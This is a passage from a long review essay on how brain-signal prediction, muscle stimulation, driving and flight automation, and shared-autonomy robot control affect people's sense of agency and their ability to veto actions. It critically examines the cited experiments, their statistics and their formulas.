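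Saving 130 milliseconds is useful, but part of that gain may have come from muscle activity that begins before the foot visibly moves. The driver has already started the action by then, so a machine that brakes at that point removes only the chance to abort it. If the machine brakes on the EEG alone, it could act before the driver has started.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen emergency higher than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A designer cannot tell from a high AUC how often the car would brake for no reason, because that also depends on the chosen threshold and on how often the classifier makes a judgement. If it made ten judgements a second and wrongly detected an emergency in one of every 10,000, the car would brake for no reason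 three or four times an hour. In the simulator a real emergency came at least every 40 seconds, but on public roads a driver may go for months without one, so nearly all the detections would be false.

A driver may have a change of mind even after a system has perfectly detected their intention. Blankertz and colleagues point out that a driver preparing to brake might realise that avoiding the obstacle is better. They conclude from the duel that "no critical actions should be triggered in this way", because the gain in speed removes the person's chance to reconsider. The point of no return varies from one movement to the next, and they doubt that a machine could tell whether a person had passed it in a particular case.

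### What a machine leaves of the veto

Suppose a person starts preparing a movement 500 milliseconds before it would begin, and needs 200 milliseconds to cancel it after receiving new information. Unaided, they can use anything they learn in the first 300 milliseconds. Now suppose a machine detects the preparation and acts slightly earlier than the person would, unless they have finished cancelling by then. The 300 milliseconds shrink by however much earlier the machine acts.

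| How early the machine acts | Latest useful information, before the person would have moved | Time in which information can still help | Time between Libet's conscious intention and the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 200 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 250 ms | 150 ms |
| 100 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms | 100 ms |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 100 ms | 0 ms |

The last column uses the time at which Libet's participants reported their intention, 200 milliseconds before moving. If those reports are accurate, a machine that acts 200 milliseconds early acts just as the person becomes aware of intending to move. If the intention is accessible 1.5 seconds before the movement, as the beep results suggest, the person has 1.3 seconds to notice it before the machine acts. The 500 milliseconds of preparation are an assumption. Using Matsuhashi and Hallett's shorter cancelling time of 130 milliseconds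 would add 70 milliseconds to each entry in the third column.

The table covers only the start of the movement. In the duel, the pedal went down an average of 316 milliseconds after the first muscle activity, and participants sometimes aborted early in that interval. With a stimulator that moves the leg, the pedal still has to be pressed, so the wearer might be able to pull back. An electronic brake that acts directly on the wheels skips the leg movement. If it acts 100 milliseconds before the muscle would have become active, braking starts 416 milliseconds before the driver would have pressed the pedal, and the driver can no longer use that time to abort.

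To stop their own movement, people only have to withhold or reverse it, but to cancel an action a machine has already taken, they have to notice it, judge that it is wrong and make a new movement, such as pressing a button. If a brake engaged by mistake and slowed the car at 5 m/s², the car would lose between 5 and 9 km/h in the 300 to 500 milliseconds of a choice reaction. With the average driver response time of 1.1 seconds, it would lose about 20 km/h before the driver overrode the brake. Taking back the whole task of driving usually takes longer still.

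A designer can keep some of the gain in speed without giving up the person's veto by using the prediction to trigger only a harmless action. Blankertz and colleagues suggest tightening the seat belts when braking is predicted, which does little damage if the driver then decides not to brake. A machine could also extend the veto by detecting that a person is trying to abort a movement and blocking the movement's effect. For example, it could keep a gun from firing after the finger has begun to pull the trigger.

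## The feeling of being in control and what automation does to it

People have little reason to stop a movement that feels like their own and seems to be going well, even if a machine started it. Whether they use a veto therefore depends partly on their sense of agency. Automation can weaken or strengthen this feeling, sometimes without a matching change in how much control the person has.

### Where the feeling comes from

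For several decades, the leading explanation of the feeling of control was the comparator model, in which the brain predicts what the person will see, hear and feel when it sends a command to the muscles. If the feedback matches the prediction, the person feels that they caused the result, and if it does not, the feeling weakens. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) consider the model useful for explaining how people feel in control of their own bodies, but usually insufficient for events outside the body. They cite an experiment in which people felt some control over another person's movements if they heard instructions describing each movement before it happened. The participants' brains had sent no command to move, so there was no prediction to compare with the feedback.

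The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer they caused an action, much as they infer other causes. The inference is strongest when a thought about the action comes shortly before it (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and nothing else seems to have caused it (exclusivity). The spoken names in Wegner and Wheatley's shared-mouse experiment supplied such a thought. An automatic brake that engages just as the driver thinks of braking meets the first two conditions, and it also meets the third if the driver does not notice the system.

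Cue integration theory combines the two explanations. The brain weighs several cues, such as the match between predicted and actual movement, the success of the action and what the person knows about the machine, and gives more weight to reliable cues. In the standard mathematical form, the weight of cue i is

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ(1/σⱼ²)

where σᵢ² is the cue's variance, a measure of how noisy it is. If the cue from the movement has four times the variance of the cue from the outcome, the movement gets a weight of 0.2 and the outcome 0.8. Studies of automation seldom measure these variances, so the theory explains their results afterwards more easily than it predicts them.

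### Asking people and timing them

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt, usually on a seven- or nine-point scale. Wen and colleagues warn that participants who notice differences between experimental conditions tend to rate them differently, even if they felt equally in control in each. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find.

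The main indirect measure, intentional binding, relies on an illusion. When people press a button that causes a beep, they tend to perceive the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the interval feels shorter. Coyle, Moore and colleagues measured this with Libet's clock in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*. Participants reported the time of the press or the beep, and the researchers compared these reports with those from trials in which only one of the two occurred. For an ordinary button and a beep 250 milliseconds later, the perceived press shifted about 7 milliseconds later and the perceived beep 36 milliseconds earlier, a total binding of 43 milliseconds. Asking people to estimate the interval is quicker, but it cannot show which event shifted.

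Binding became popular because it seemed to disappear or reverse when a movement was involuntary, for example when a magnetic pulse to the brain made a finger twitch. Later experiments cast doubt on the link with intention. *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* found that mechanical causes produce binding too. In *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, an experiment led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom, participants in virtual reality showed the same amount of binding with and without an intentional action, as long as what they perceived matched in time and space. Binding may therefore show only that people believe one event caused another. According to *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, this explanation also fits the reversal after a magnetic pulse, and the effect of intention was rather small in the studies that found one.

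Binding also doesn't reliably match what people report. Dewey and Knoblich (2014), in *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency*, tested 78 people and found no significant correlation between their binding and their ratings. They also describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which one person started a movement and a second person was carried along. Both showed binding, but only the first reported having caused the effect. Interval estimates are therefore weak evidence about felt control unless direct ratings support the same conclusion.

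### Automating a manoeuvre step by step

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, watched a simulated aircraft follow its route. When another aircraft got in the way, the system marked it with a red circle. At the lowest level of automation, participants chose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the system took over one more step, first choosing the heading, then setting it and finally engaging it, so at the highest level participants only watched.

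After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had resolved the conflict. Participants estimated the time between the engagement and the message. After nine trials at each level, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre, from 0 to 3. With every step towards full automation, the estimates grew longer and the ratings fell. Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, so the decline across those levels must come from no longer doing the earlier steps themselves. People felt less responsible for a manoeuvre that the machine had chosen, even though they still triggered it.

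The ratings support this conclusion better than the time estimates do. At 750 milliseconds, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates, although binding in simple button tasks is usually strongest at even shorter intervals. At the highest level, participants had no button press to time from, so they had to start from a light and a sound instead. Berberian and colleagues point to an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's estimates and ratings. But each correlation rested on only four pairs of averages, and any two measures that both change steadily with automation would correlate strongly. The correlation does not conflict with Dewey and Knoblich's finding, which was about differences between people. The ratings have a weakness too, because participants could easily see that the levels differed.

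Researchers have also tested which lost choice matters most. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, report that Zanatto and colleagues separately restricted people's choice of what to do, whether to do it and when. Restricting the first two lowered the sense of agency, but restricting the timing had no significant effect. This suggests that people can give up choosing when to act without losing much of their sense of agency, at least when nothing depends on the timing.

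Chen and Zhang's own results suggest that people may feel less in control when the computer limits their choice of when to act. In their experiment, 43 students pressed a key to start inflating an on-screen balloon, which the computer kept inflating until they stopped it or it burst. Students rated their control at 5.1 out of 7 when they chose both the key and the moment, and at 4.6 when the computer specified the key. The rating fell to 4.1 when they also had to press within two seconds of a prompt, and to 3.8 when the inflation started by itself. But if students ignored the prompt, the balloon started inflating anyway. They had therefore lost the choice of whether to start it as well as when, so the drop from 4.6 to 4.1 may not be due to timing alone.

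### Helping people follow a moving target

Continuous assistance can have the opposite effect. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), participants used a joystick to keep a thin cursor at the centre of a wide bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. Thirty people took part in each of two experiments, and the researchers did not tell them that a computer was altering the cursor's position. The cursor appeared at

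x = c + (1 − a)(j − c)

where c is the centre of the bar, j is the position the joystick alone would have given, and a is the level of assistance. If the joystick was 100 pixels off and the assistance was 33%, the cursor appeared 67 pixels off. With negative assistance the computer made the error larger, and with full automation the joystick had no effect at all. After each trial of about 17 seconds, participants rated their control and their performance from 1 to 7.

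| Assistance | Error shown if the joystick is 100 pixels off | Control rating, compared with no assistance | Performance rating, compared with no assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower | Lower |
| −33% | 133 pixels | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels | No significant difference | Higher |
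| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower | Higher |
| Full automation | None | Lower | Higher |

The feeling of control rose with a little assistance, levelled off, and then fell once assistance exceeded 90%. Ueda and colleagues conclude that a small contribution from the person may be enough to keep the sense of agency while performance improves as much as possible. But only the 33% level of assistance gave a significantly stronger feeling of control than no assistance, and the 90% threshold may not apply to other tasks. The researchers suggest the threshold could be higher for a tanker, which responds so slowly that the person steering it cannot easily predict its movement.

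Their explanation draws on both the comparator and cue integration. Participants could not see where the joystick alone would have put the cursor, so with modest assistance they had only a vague idea of how much the assistance changed its position, and they relied more on how well they were doing. At 95% assistance, the cursor's movement differed too obviously from their own. In a later analysis of the second experiment, participants felt less control the further the cursor was from where the joystick alone would have put it.

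### When help strengthens the feeling

Full automation lowered the sense of agency in both the aircraft and joystick experiments, but the results for partial automation differed. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In the joystick task, people kept moving throughout and saw the cursor follow the target more closely. In the aircraft task, automation took over whole steps, and Berberian and colleagues report no improvement in success that might have made up for the loss. Participants also answered different questions, about control of the cursor in the joystick task and about having caused a manoeuvre in the aircraft task.

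The joystick participants didn't know about the assistance, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and others in which people used two keys to move a dot into a square, while the computer kept the dot from moving away from the square. People felt more in control with this help than without it, as did participants in a later experiment who were told about the help. Success also seems to matter, since Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, describe a joystick task in which binding weakened with automation when people missed the target but not when they hit it.

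However, better performance does not always make up for lost control. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* reports that in assistive robotics, giving the robot more autonomy made tasks more successful and efficient but left users feeling less in control. In a cursor experiment in *The effects of prediction errors and movement speed on pseudo-haptic sensations*, people's sense of agency also rose with every increase in their share of control, without the plateau that Ueda and colleagues found.

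Coyle and colleagues looked for a threshold in assisted pointing beyond which people feel less agency. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit one of two targets while an algorithm pulled the pointer towards the nearer one. A beep followed each hit, and the participants estimated the delay between the two. Their estimates were on average 17 milliseconds too short without help and 16 too short with mild help, but 10 too long with medium help and 5 too long with strong help. Only the step from mild to medium help made a significant difference, and Coyle and colleagues interpret it as the threshold. If they are right, it is odd that strong help, which carried the pointer to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse, did not weaken the feeling further. The estimates also varied widely between people, and the overall effect only just reached significance.

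The reliability of the help may matter as well as its amount. Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, analysed data from 34 people who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and pressed an arrow key to avoid it. On some trials they chose the key themselves, and on others they had to press the one an assistance system chose. A sound followed the key press, and they estimated the delay. They underestimated it by 159 milliseconds with the least reliable system and by 127 with the most reliable. Reliability had this effect only when the system displayed its confidence in each answer. The researchers conclude that people put more mental effort into working with an unreliable system, and that this effort strengthens their sense of agency.

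Another of their results casts doubt on this conclusion. When the system did not display its confidence, people underestimated the delay by 156 milliseconds if the system chose for them, but by only 121 milliseconds if they chose freely. If binding measured the feeling of control, this would mean that people felt more in control when they had no choice. Chen and Zhang asked people directly how much control they felt and found the opposite effect of reliability. When a warning appeared before the balloon burst on 80% of trials, people rated their control at 3.9, compared with 3.5 when it appeared on 20%. Chen and Zhang attribute the disagreement to the type of error, since their system failed to give warnings rather than giving wrong ones, but the difference between ratings and binding could also explain it.

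### Feeling in control without being in control

People can feel that they caused things they did not cause. Limerick and colleagues cite an experiment by Sato and Yasuda in which participants felt a false sense of agency over an external event that matched their predictions. In ordinary life the feeling is a reasonable guide, because an action usually goes as a person predicted when the person controlled it. The feeling is less reliable with a machine that predicts what someone wants and does it, because the result matches the person's prediction even though the person did not control it.

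At 90% assistance, participants felt about as much control as they did with no assistance. But according to the joystick equation, if they had tried to move the cursor 300 pixels away from the centre of the bar, it would have moved only 30. They had almost no power to pursue a different goal, and the task gave them no reason to discover this. A person's feeling of control is therefore poor evidence of actual control when the machine is set up to produce the result the person wants. A better test is to ask the person to aim for a different result.

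People can also fail to recognise their own actions as theirs. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Farrer and colleagues in which participants attributed their own joystick movements to someone else when the cursor deviated by more than 50 degrees from the direction they had moved. Coyle and colleagues mention Ouija boards, whose users push a pointer without feeling that they are doing so, and facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand while that person types. Controlled tests have shown that helpers often write the messages themselves without realising it.

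People may find it easier to disown an action that turns out badly. *It's Not My Fault* found weaker binding when an action led to a loss of money. If the same holds for the feeling of control, a driver might feel less involved in a swerve that ended in a crash than in an identical swerve that avoided one. A person who says "that wasn't me" after an accident may be sincere, but investigators would still need a record of what the person and the machine each did.

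### What the feeling is good for

The sense of agency may be useful even if it is a poor measure of control. Wen and colleagues argue that drivers who lose it may stop engaging with the driving and rely too heavily on the automation, which would worsen the out-of-the-loop problem. This is plausible, but people could also feel in control because they are paying attention. Berberian and colleagues left it to future research to test whether systems that strengthen people's sense of agency also improve performance.

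Feeling in control may also encourage people to take risks. Chen and Zhang's participants let the balloon grow to an average of 22.5 pumps on trials where they felt more in control and 19.8 where they felt less, counting only balloons that did not burst. The researchers conclude that the sense of agency explains how automation changes risk-taking. But they measured the feeling after each balloon rather than manipulating it, so a good result could have raised the rating. The extra pumps were also not necessarily reckless, because stopping at about 32 pumps would have earned the most money if the bursting points were spread evenly over the range the researchers set.

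In theory, the sense of agency could help people detect errors, because a mismatch between prediction and feedback might alert them that something is wrong. The joystick results suggest that this sense is not very sensitive. When the computer made every error a third larger, participants rated their performance clearly lower, but their ratings of control did not fall significantly. Someone who relied on feeling in control to detect a fault could therefore miss a moderate one.

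The evidence on what makes people accept a system is better, and it suggests that reliability is the main factor. Vantrepotte and colleagues' participants rated the least reliable system 45 out of 100 for usefulness and the most reliable one 67, although binding was weakest with the most reliable system. Participants also rated systems about five points higher for both usefulness and satisfaction when the systems displayed their confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues cite an earlier study by Le Goff and colleagues, in which people's sense of agency, performance and acceptance all improved when a system communicated what it was about to do. Since all three improved, the study does not show that people accepted the system because they felt more in control.

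## Devices that move a person's muscles before the person does

Electrical muscle stimulation acts on the person's own body, unlike the machines in the aircraft, joystick and balloon experiments, which acted on something outside it. Electrodes on the skin send short pulses of current into a muscle, which contracts whether or not the person wants it to. Rehabilitation specialists first used the technique to restore movement after injuries such as spinal cord damage. Researchers in human-computer interaction have since used it to steer pedestrians, make people drum in time and make a person's hand shake a spray can.

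Most of the experiments below stimulate a forearm muscle that bends the ring finger, because this finger moves reliably without moving the fingers beside it. The researchers adjust the current for each person until the finger taps without pain. The current also causes a tingle, which can reveal that the device is acting, so some experiments include sham stimulation that tingles without moving the finger.

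A stimulated muscle can contract before the person's own command reaches it. The preemptive gain is the time this saves:

preemptive gain = unaided reaction time − reaction time with the device

Someone who taps 250 milliseconds after a signal unaided, and 170 milliseconds after it with the device, has a preemptive gain of 80 milliseconds.

Nearly all the evidence comes from one network of researchers. Pedro Lopes of the University of Chicago worked on five of the six studies in this section, and Shunichi Kasahara of Sony's computer science laboratories worked on three of those five. Their experiments each had 12 to 18 participants and measured finger taps, so the results may not hold for larger movements or other groups of people.

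### Half the feeling of control at 80 milliseconds

In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) asked twelve people to tap a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared. Each person made 50 taps. Each time, a device stimulated the finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after, while vibrating motors on the arm masked the tingle. Participants then rated the tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

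When the stimulation came within 10 milliseconds of the target's appearance, the average rating was 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, and so saved no time, the average was 6.81. To describe what happened in between, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to everyone's ratings:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(P − t₀)))

Here A is the feeling of agency on a scale from 0 to 1, P is the preemptive gain in milliseconds, t₀ = 77.6 is the gain at which A is one half, and k = 0.017 sets how steeply the curve falls. The published formula has a minus sign in front of k, which would mean that people feel more agency the earlier the device moves them. The researchers' examples show that this is a misprint, since agency falls from 0.65 at a gain of 50 milliseconds to 0.18 at 190. The corrected formula gives slightly lower agency values of 0.62 and 0.13 for these gains.

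| Preemptive gain | Formula | Agency from 0 to 1 | Equivalent rating from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 1 / (1 + e^−1.32) | 0.79 | 5.7 |
| 80 ms | 1 / (1 + e^0.04) | 0.49 | 3.9 |
| 160 ms | 1 / (1 + e^1.40) | 0.20 | 2.2 |

The 80-millisecond gain that Kasahara and colleagues call optimal is only the point at which half the feeling of agency has gone. They say it gives equal weight to speed and agency. The feeling of agency also falls fastest at that point, by about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale for each further 10 milliseconds.

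People probably felt that some taps were entirely their own and others hardly theirs at all, so an average of one half does not mean that they felt half in control of each tap. For gains between 0 and 80 milliseconds, the ratings averaged 5.13 with a standard deviation of 2.16, a wide spread for a seven-point scale. One participant said afterwards that on the taps rated 7, "I did not notice that I was moved" by the device.

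### What the person contributed to the tap

In a second study, twelve other people tapped with stimulation that came 160 milliseconds after the target. The researchers calculated this delay by subtracting the intended gain of 80 milliseconds and the 40 milliseconds between stimulation and tap from a typical reaction time of 280 milliseconds. Participants felt significantly more agency than when the stimulation came together with the target, but less than when they tapped by themselves with only a sham tingle (an average rating of 6.4).

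The researchers also told participants to relax and let the device move the finger, again after 160 milliseconds. These taps got an average rating of 1.1, but they were not statistically significantly later than the taps people were trying to make. Trying to tap made the movement feel like the person's own, but the device apparently set the timing in both cases.

This second study probably did not test a gain of 80 milliseconds, because its participants were quicker than the researchers had assumed, with an average unaided reaction time of 229 milliseconds. If the finger again tapped 40 milliseconds after the stimulation, it tapped 200 milliseconds after the target, a gain of only 29 milliseconds for the average participant. The fastest participant, at 180 milliseconds, would have tapped before the device took effect. The study shows that people feel more agency when stimulation comes later,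 but the claim about 80 milliseconds is based on the curve from the first study.

Participants also had nothing to decide once a trial had begun. They had one target, one finger to use and no reason not to tap. Kasahara and colleagues removed choice on purpose, because people tend to justify their choices afterwards, which could have distorted the ratings. Each participant had therefore already planned to tap when the target appeared, and the device carried out that plan early.

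The researchers used their curve to improve the ruler-catching strap. The original strap closed the hand about 190 milliseconds sooner than the wearer would have, which corresponds to the agency of 0.18 in their example. They calculated that if the strap stimulated the muscles later, closing the hand only 50 milliseconds sooner than the wearer would have, the wearer could still catch the ruler and agency would be 0.65. They did not test this timing on wearers, and an agency of 0.65 still means feeling well short of fully in control.

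### A smaller gain in the replication

*Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* (Kasahara, Takada and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first study with 18 people and a more precise touch sensor. The new sensor registered a tap within a millisecond, whereas the earlier touchscreen had added about 60 milliseconds that the researchers had to subtract. The researchers settled on a gain of 40 milliseconds, at which 15 of the 18 people still had an agency score above one half. They attribute the lower figure to the better sensor. Their standard is also stricter than choosing the gain at which the average person scores one half, since many people would score below that.

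The researchers then used this timing for training. After practising with a gain of 40 milliseconds, people reacted about 8 milliseconds faster than before, even with the device removed. They did not improve significantly after practising with stimulation that came at the same time as the signal or after their own reaction. The researchers conclude that people need to feel agency during training to keep the extra speed. However, the kinds of training differed in timing as well as in how much agency people felt, so timing alone could explain the result.

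### When the person and the device choose differently

In *Whose Touch is This?*, Tajima and colleagues (2022) had fifteen participants do a version of the Stroop test, which uses colour words printed in the wrong colour. Participants first received an instruction, such as to touch the red colour or the blue text. The screen then showed "red" in blue letters on one side and "blue" in red letters on the other, and they had to tap the correct side with the ring finger of the hand on that side. Without stimulation, they took 516 milliseconds on average and were right about 77% of the time.

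In the main experiment, the device moved one of the two ring fingers between 100 and 600 milliseconds after the words appeared. It gave the correct answer on half the trials and the wrong one on the other half. Over 1,680 trials, two patterns emerged:

- When the person and the device touched the same side, people felt less agency the earlier the device acted, along a smooth curve like the one from 2019. At any given timing, they felt more agency if the answer was right.
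- When they touched different sides, the ratings were mostly either high or low. People felt agency if they had touched first and little if the device had.

Tajima and colleagues also calculated the stimulation time, measured from when the words appeared, at which people felt half the full agency. They give 327 milliseconds for wrong answers and 379 for right ones, but describe the stimulation for right answers as the earlier of the two, so they probably swapped the numbers. If success makes people feel more agency, the device should be able to act earlier when it gives the right answer. The apparatus added 100 milliseconds, so the taps came at 427 and 479 milliseconds. If the numbers were swapped, the taps came about 89 milliseconds earlier than the unaided average for right answers and 37 milliseconds earlier for wrong ones.

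The way the researchers sorted the trials may have exaggerated the effect of success. They counted a trial as agreement if all the touches were on one side, even if there was only one touch. If the device tapped the wrong side early, a person who was about to tap the correct side could see the error message and stop. The trial would then count as agreement on a wrong answer, even though the person had been about to choose the other side. The person would naturally feel little agency over that answer. Participants usually knew the correct answer and often had time to stop, so there could have been many such trials.

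### Waiting for the person's own muscle

A device that moves a person's muscles before the person does has to guess what the person will do. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) avoid the guess in *Myo Action* by letting the person start. Their device, Myo-Action, records the electrical activity of a forearm muscle and, when that activity rises, stimulates the same muscle for 40 milliseconds. Its electronics respond in about 0.3 milliseconds.

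A device can speed up a contraction that is already under way, because a muscle becomes electrically active tens of milliseconds before it moves anything. The nervous system tends to activate weaker, slower muscle fibres before stronger, faster ones, which helps people control their force precisely. A current through the skin activates both kinds at once, so force builds up sooner. Tanaka and colleagues cite an experiment in which the delay before a contraction took effect was 22.8 milliseconds when people contracted the muscle themselves and 9.7 milliseconds when a current contracted it.

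Twelve people tried the device. In the first task, which required no decision, they tapped a sensor whenever a green light came on. Stimulation reduced their average response time from 198.6 to 175.3 milliseconds. In the second task, they had to tap if the light was green and keep still if it was red. They also did this task with a comparison device that stimulated the finger on every trial at a preset time, as in *Preemptive Action*. They rated their control from 1 to 7.

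| Result | Myo-Action | Stimulation at a preset time |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating after a green light | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Control rating after a red light | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Correct responses | 89.2% | 50.4% |
| Reaction time after a green light | 242 ms | 232 ms |

After a red light, the preset device moved a finger that the wearer was trying to keep still. The low rating on these trials suggests that people notice when their finger taps against their will, although people in Wegner and Wheatley's mouse experiment sometimes took another person's movement for their own. Three participants said they became less engaged with the task on these trials, and one of them stopped paying attention.

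The difference in accuracy is weaker evidence about Myo-Action than it seems, because a device that taps on every trial gets every green light right and every red light wrong, scoring about 50% however well the person decides. The two devices also differed slightly in speed. Based on the slope of the 2019 curve, the preset device's extra 10 milliseconds would explain about a quarter of a point of the 1.8-point difference after green lights.

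The experiment also does not show whether Myo-Action leaves the feeling of control intact, because participants did not rate any taps without stimulation. It shows only that they felt more control with Myo-Action than with the preset device. The gain in speed was smaller when participants had to decide, at about 16 milliseconds over their practice trials. Practice always came first, so some of that gain may be due to experience with the task.

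### False alarms and second thoughts

Myo-Action sometimes stimulated people who did not intend to tap. Tanaka and colleagues attribute the errors in the second task, about 11% of trials, to these false activations. If all these errors came after red lights, participants tapped in roughly one in five of the trials where they should have kept still. The researchers summarise the device's accuracy with an F1 score of 0.95, which combines false activations and missed taps into a number between 0 and 1. They relied on participants to report what they had intended. They also gave the device an off button, which would help a wearer who is moving about and tensing muscles for other reasons.

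A false activation may also be a tap that the person began but would have abandoned. Tanaka and colleagues treat the muscle signal as a sign that the person has committed to moving, but people using the force-sensing mouse button often reversed a movement after that stage. In effect, Myo-Action makes the point of no return for completing the tap earlier, at about the time the muscle becomes active. The wearer can still veto the tap while preparing it, but loses most of the chance to abort it after that.

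### Testing the feeling without asking about it

*The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai et al., 2024) provides the only evidence here from outside the network of researchers around Lopes and Kasahara. Participants in Osaka held a switch down, released it when they wished and pressed it again as quickly as possible. The release triggered the stimulation, so here too the person had to move first. A tone sounded 250 milliseconds after the press. The researchers measured intentional binding by asking people when the press or the tone had occurred.

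In a first experiment with 48 people, participants perceived their own switch presses 36 milliseconds later, and so closer to the tone, when a tone followed than when none did. When an electric current moved their muscles to press the switch, the shift was 13 milliseconds and not significant. But the tone seemed to come early in every condition, even after a tingle that caused no movement, so only the perceived time of the press could distinguish voluntary from involuntary movements.

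The researchers then tried six delays between the release and the stimulation with 17 people. They chose 20 milliseconds, the only delay that gave a statistically significant shift in the perceived time of the press. At that delay, the device sped up the press, and the perceived time shifted by 23 milliseconds. The evidence for this choice is weak, because the perceived time also shifted by 23 milliseconds when people felt only a sham tingle. That shift was not significant because people's answers varied more. A delay of 60 milliseconds gave a larger average shift of 31 milliseconds, which was also not significant.

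With the 20-millisecond delay, participants gave their feeling of agency a median rating of 4 out of 7, significantly lower than for presses with the sham tingle. When ten other people used the same delay in a reaction task, Nagai and colleagues found no significant difference from the sham, but ten people are too few to show that the feeling of agency wasn't reduced. The study does support the finding that a device can speed up a movement after the person has started it.

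### Preparing the brain without moving the hand

A device can also try to make the person's own command take effect sooner. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces small currents in the brain. They gave a single pulse over the area that controls hand movements, just as the person was signalled to react. The pulse was about a fifth weaker than the weakest one that would activate the muscle, so the hand would stay still if the person did nothing. It was meant to make the brain cells in that area easier to activate.

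Twelve people pressed a key when they saw a flash and heard a beep. They felt more agency with this pulse than with muscle stimulation, and not significantly less than with a sham pulse to an area unrelated to movement. But the main analysis found no significant difference in reaction time between the conditions (p = 0.097). The reported gain of about 8 milliseconds comes from an additional analysis that allowed for trial-to-trial variation. People have little reason to feel less in control when a pulse changes their movement so slightly. The experiment also included no choices, so it did not test whether people could still change their minds.

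The researchers had timed the muscle stimulation to save about as little time as the magnetic pulse did. According to the 2019 curve, people should have kept most of their feeling of agency, but they rated the stimulation lower than Kasahara's participants had. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people rate each condition relative to the others they experience. Nothing else in this experiment moved people's fingers for them, whereas the 2019 study included stimulation that felt much less voluntary. The team also cites an experiment in which people no longer felt in control on half of the trials when the gain was about 40 milliseconds. A designer therefore can't assume that 80 milliseconds, or any other single number from one experiment, will hold for another device.

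### How much speed is lost by waiting

A device that acts before the person commits to moving can save almost the whole reaction time. In *Preemptive Action*, when the stimulation came at the same time as the target, the finger tapped after 17 milliseconds on average, compared with 229 milliseconds unaided. A device that waits for the first muscle signal can save only part of the time between that signal and the tap.

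| Design | What starts it | Time saved | If the person decides not to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation together with the target | The target | About 210 ms | The finger taps anyway |
| Preemptive Action | A preset delay after the target | 80 ms intended | The finger taps anyway |
| Myo-Action | The person's muscle activity | 23 ms, or about 16 ms with a decision | The finger stays still, apart from false activations |
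| Primed Action | The signal to react | About 8 ms, if any | The finger should stay still |

A trigger based on brain activity falls between a preset delay and a muscle signal. In their paper on Myo-Action, Tanaka and colleagues describe a system by Gehrke and others that stimulates the muscle when EEG shows a pattern that typically precedes movement. People kept more of their sense of agency with it, but its false-alarm and miss rates reached about 30%. Its developers did not report reaction times.

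If a brake could save the same amounts of time, a car travelling at 50 km/h would start braking about 1.1 metres earlier with the 80-millisecond gain and 0.3 metres earlier with the 23-millisecond gain. How much time a device can save after the muscle becomes active depends on the movement. A finger tap is over so quickly that little can be saved. Pressing a pedal takes longer, so an electronic brake that responded to the muscle signal could save most of the roughly 300 milliseconds between the first activity in the calf and the press.

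## Mixing human and machine commands

A muscle stimulator either contracts a muscle or leaves it alone, so we can ask whether the person or the device started a particular tap. The question is harder with a robot arm steered by joystick, because the person and the machine can both contribute to every moment of the movement. Roboticists call this shared autonomy, a form of shared control in which the machine usually estimates the person's goal and helps them reach it.

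People who control a robot arm with a joystick often need help from automation. The robot's hand can move in three directions and turn in three more, but a joystick has only two or three axes. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people lined up a fork with a piece of food by controlling two of the six movements at a time and pressing a button to switch to another pair. A machine set to reach the right piece of food could do most of this work.

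### From a push on the joystick to a movement

The system repeats a cycle many times a second (50 in Javdani and colleagues' work). In each cycle, it records the user's input, estimates the goal, computes its own command and combines this with the user's command.

Estimating the goal is called intent inference. The designer usually gives the system a list of possible goals, such as the objects on a table, and the system updates the probability of each with Bayes' rule:

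P(g | u₁ … uₜ) = P(u₁ … uₜ | g) P(g) / Σ P(u₁ … uₜ | g′) P(g′)

Here g is one goal, u₁ … uₜ are the user's inputs so far, P(g) is the probability of that goal before any input, and the sum runs over every goal g′ on the list. The rule needs a model of how people steer. In the model Javdani and colleagues use, an input becomes exponentially less likely the more it would set back someone who wanted that goal. A person who wants a cup is therefore likely to push straight towards it and unlikely to push away from it, though they might do so by mistake.

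Suppose a person is equally likely to want either of two cups, A and B, and people push towards the cup they want three times as often as towards the other. The probability that the person wants A is 0.75 after one push towards A, 0.90 after two, and 0.96 after three.
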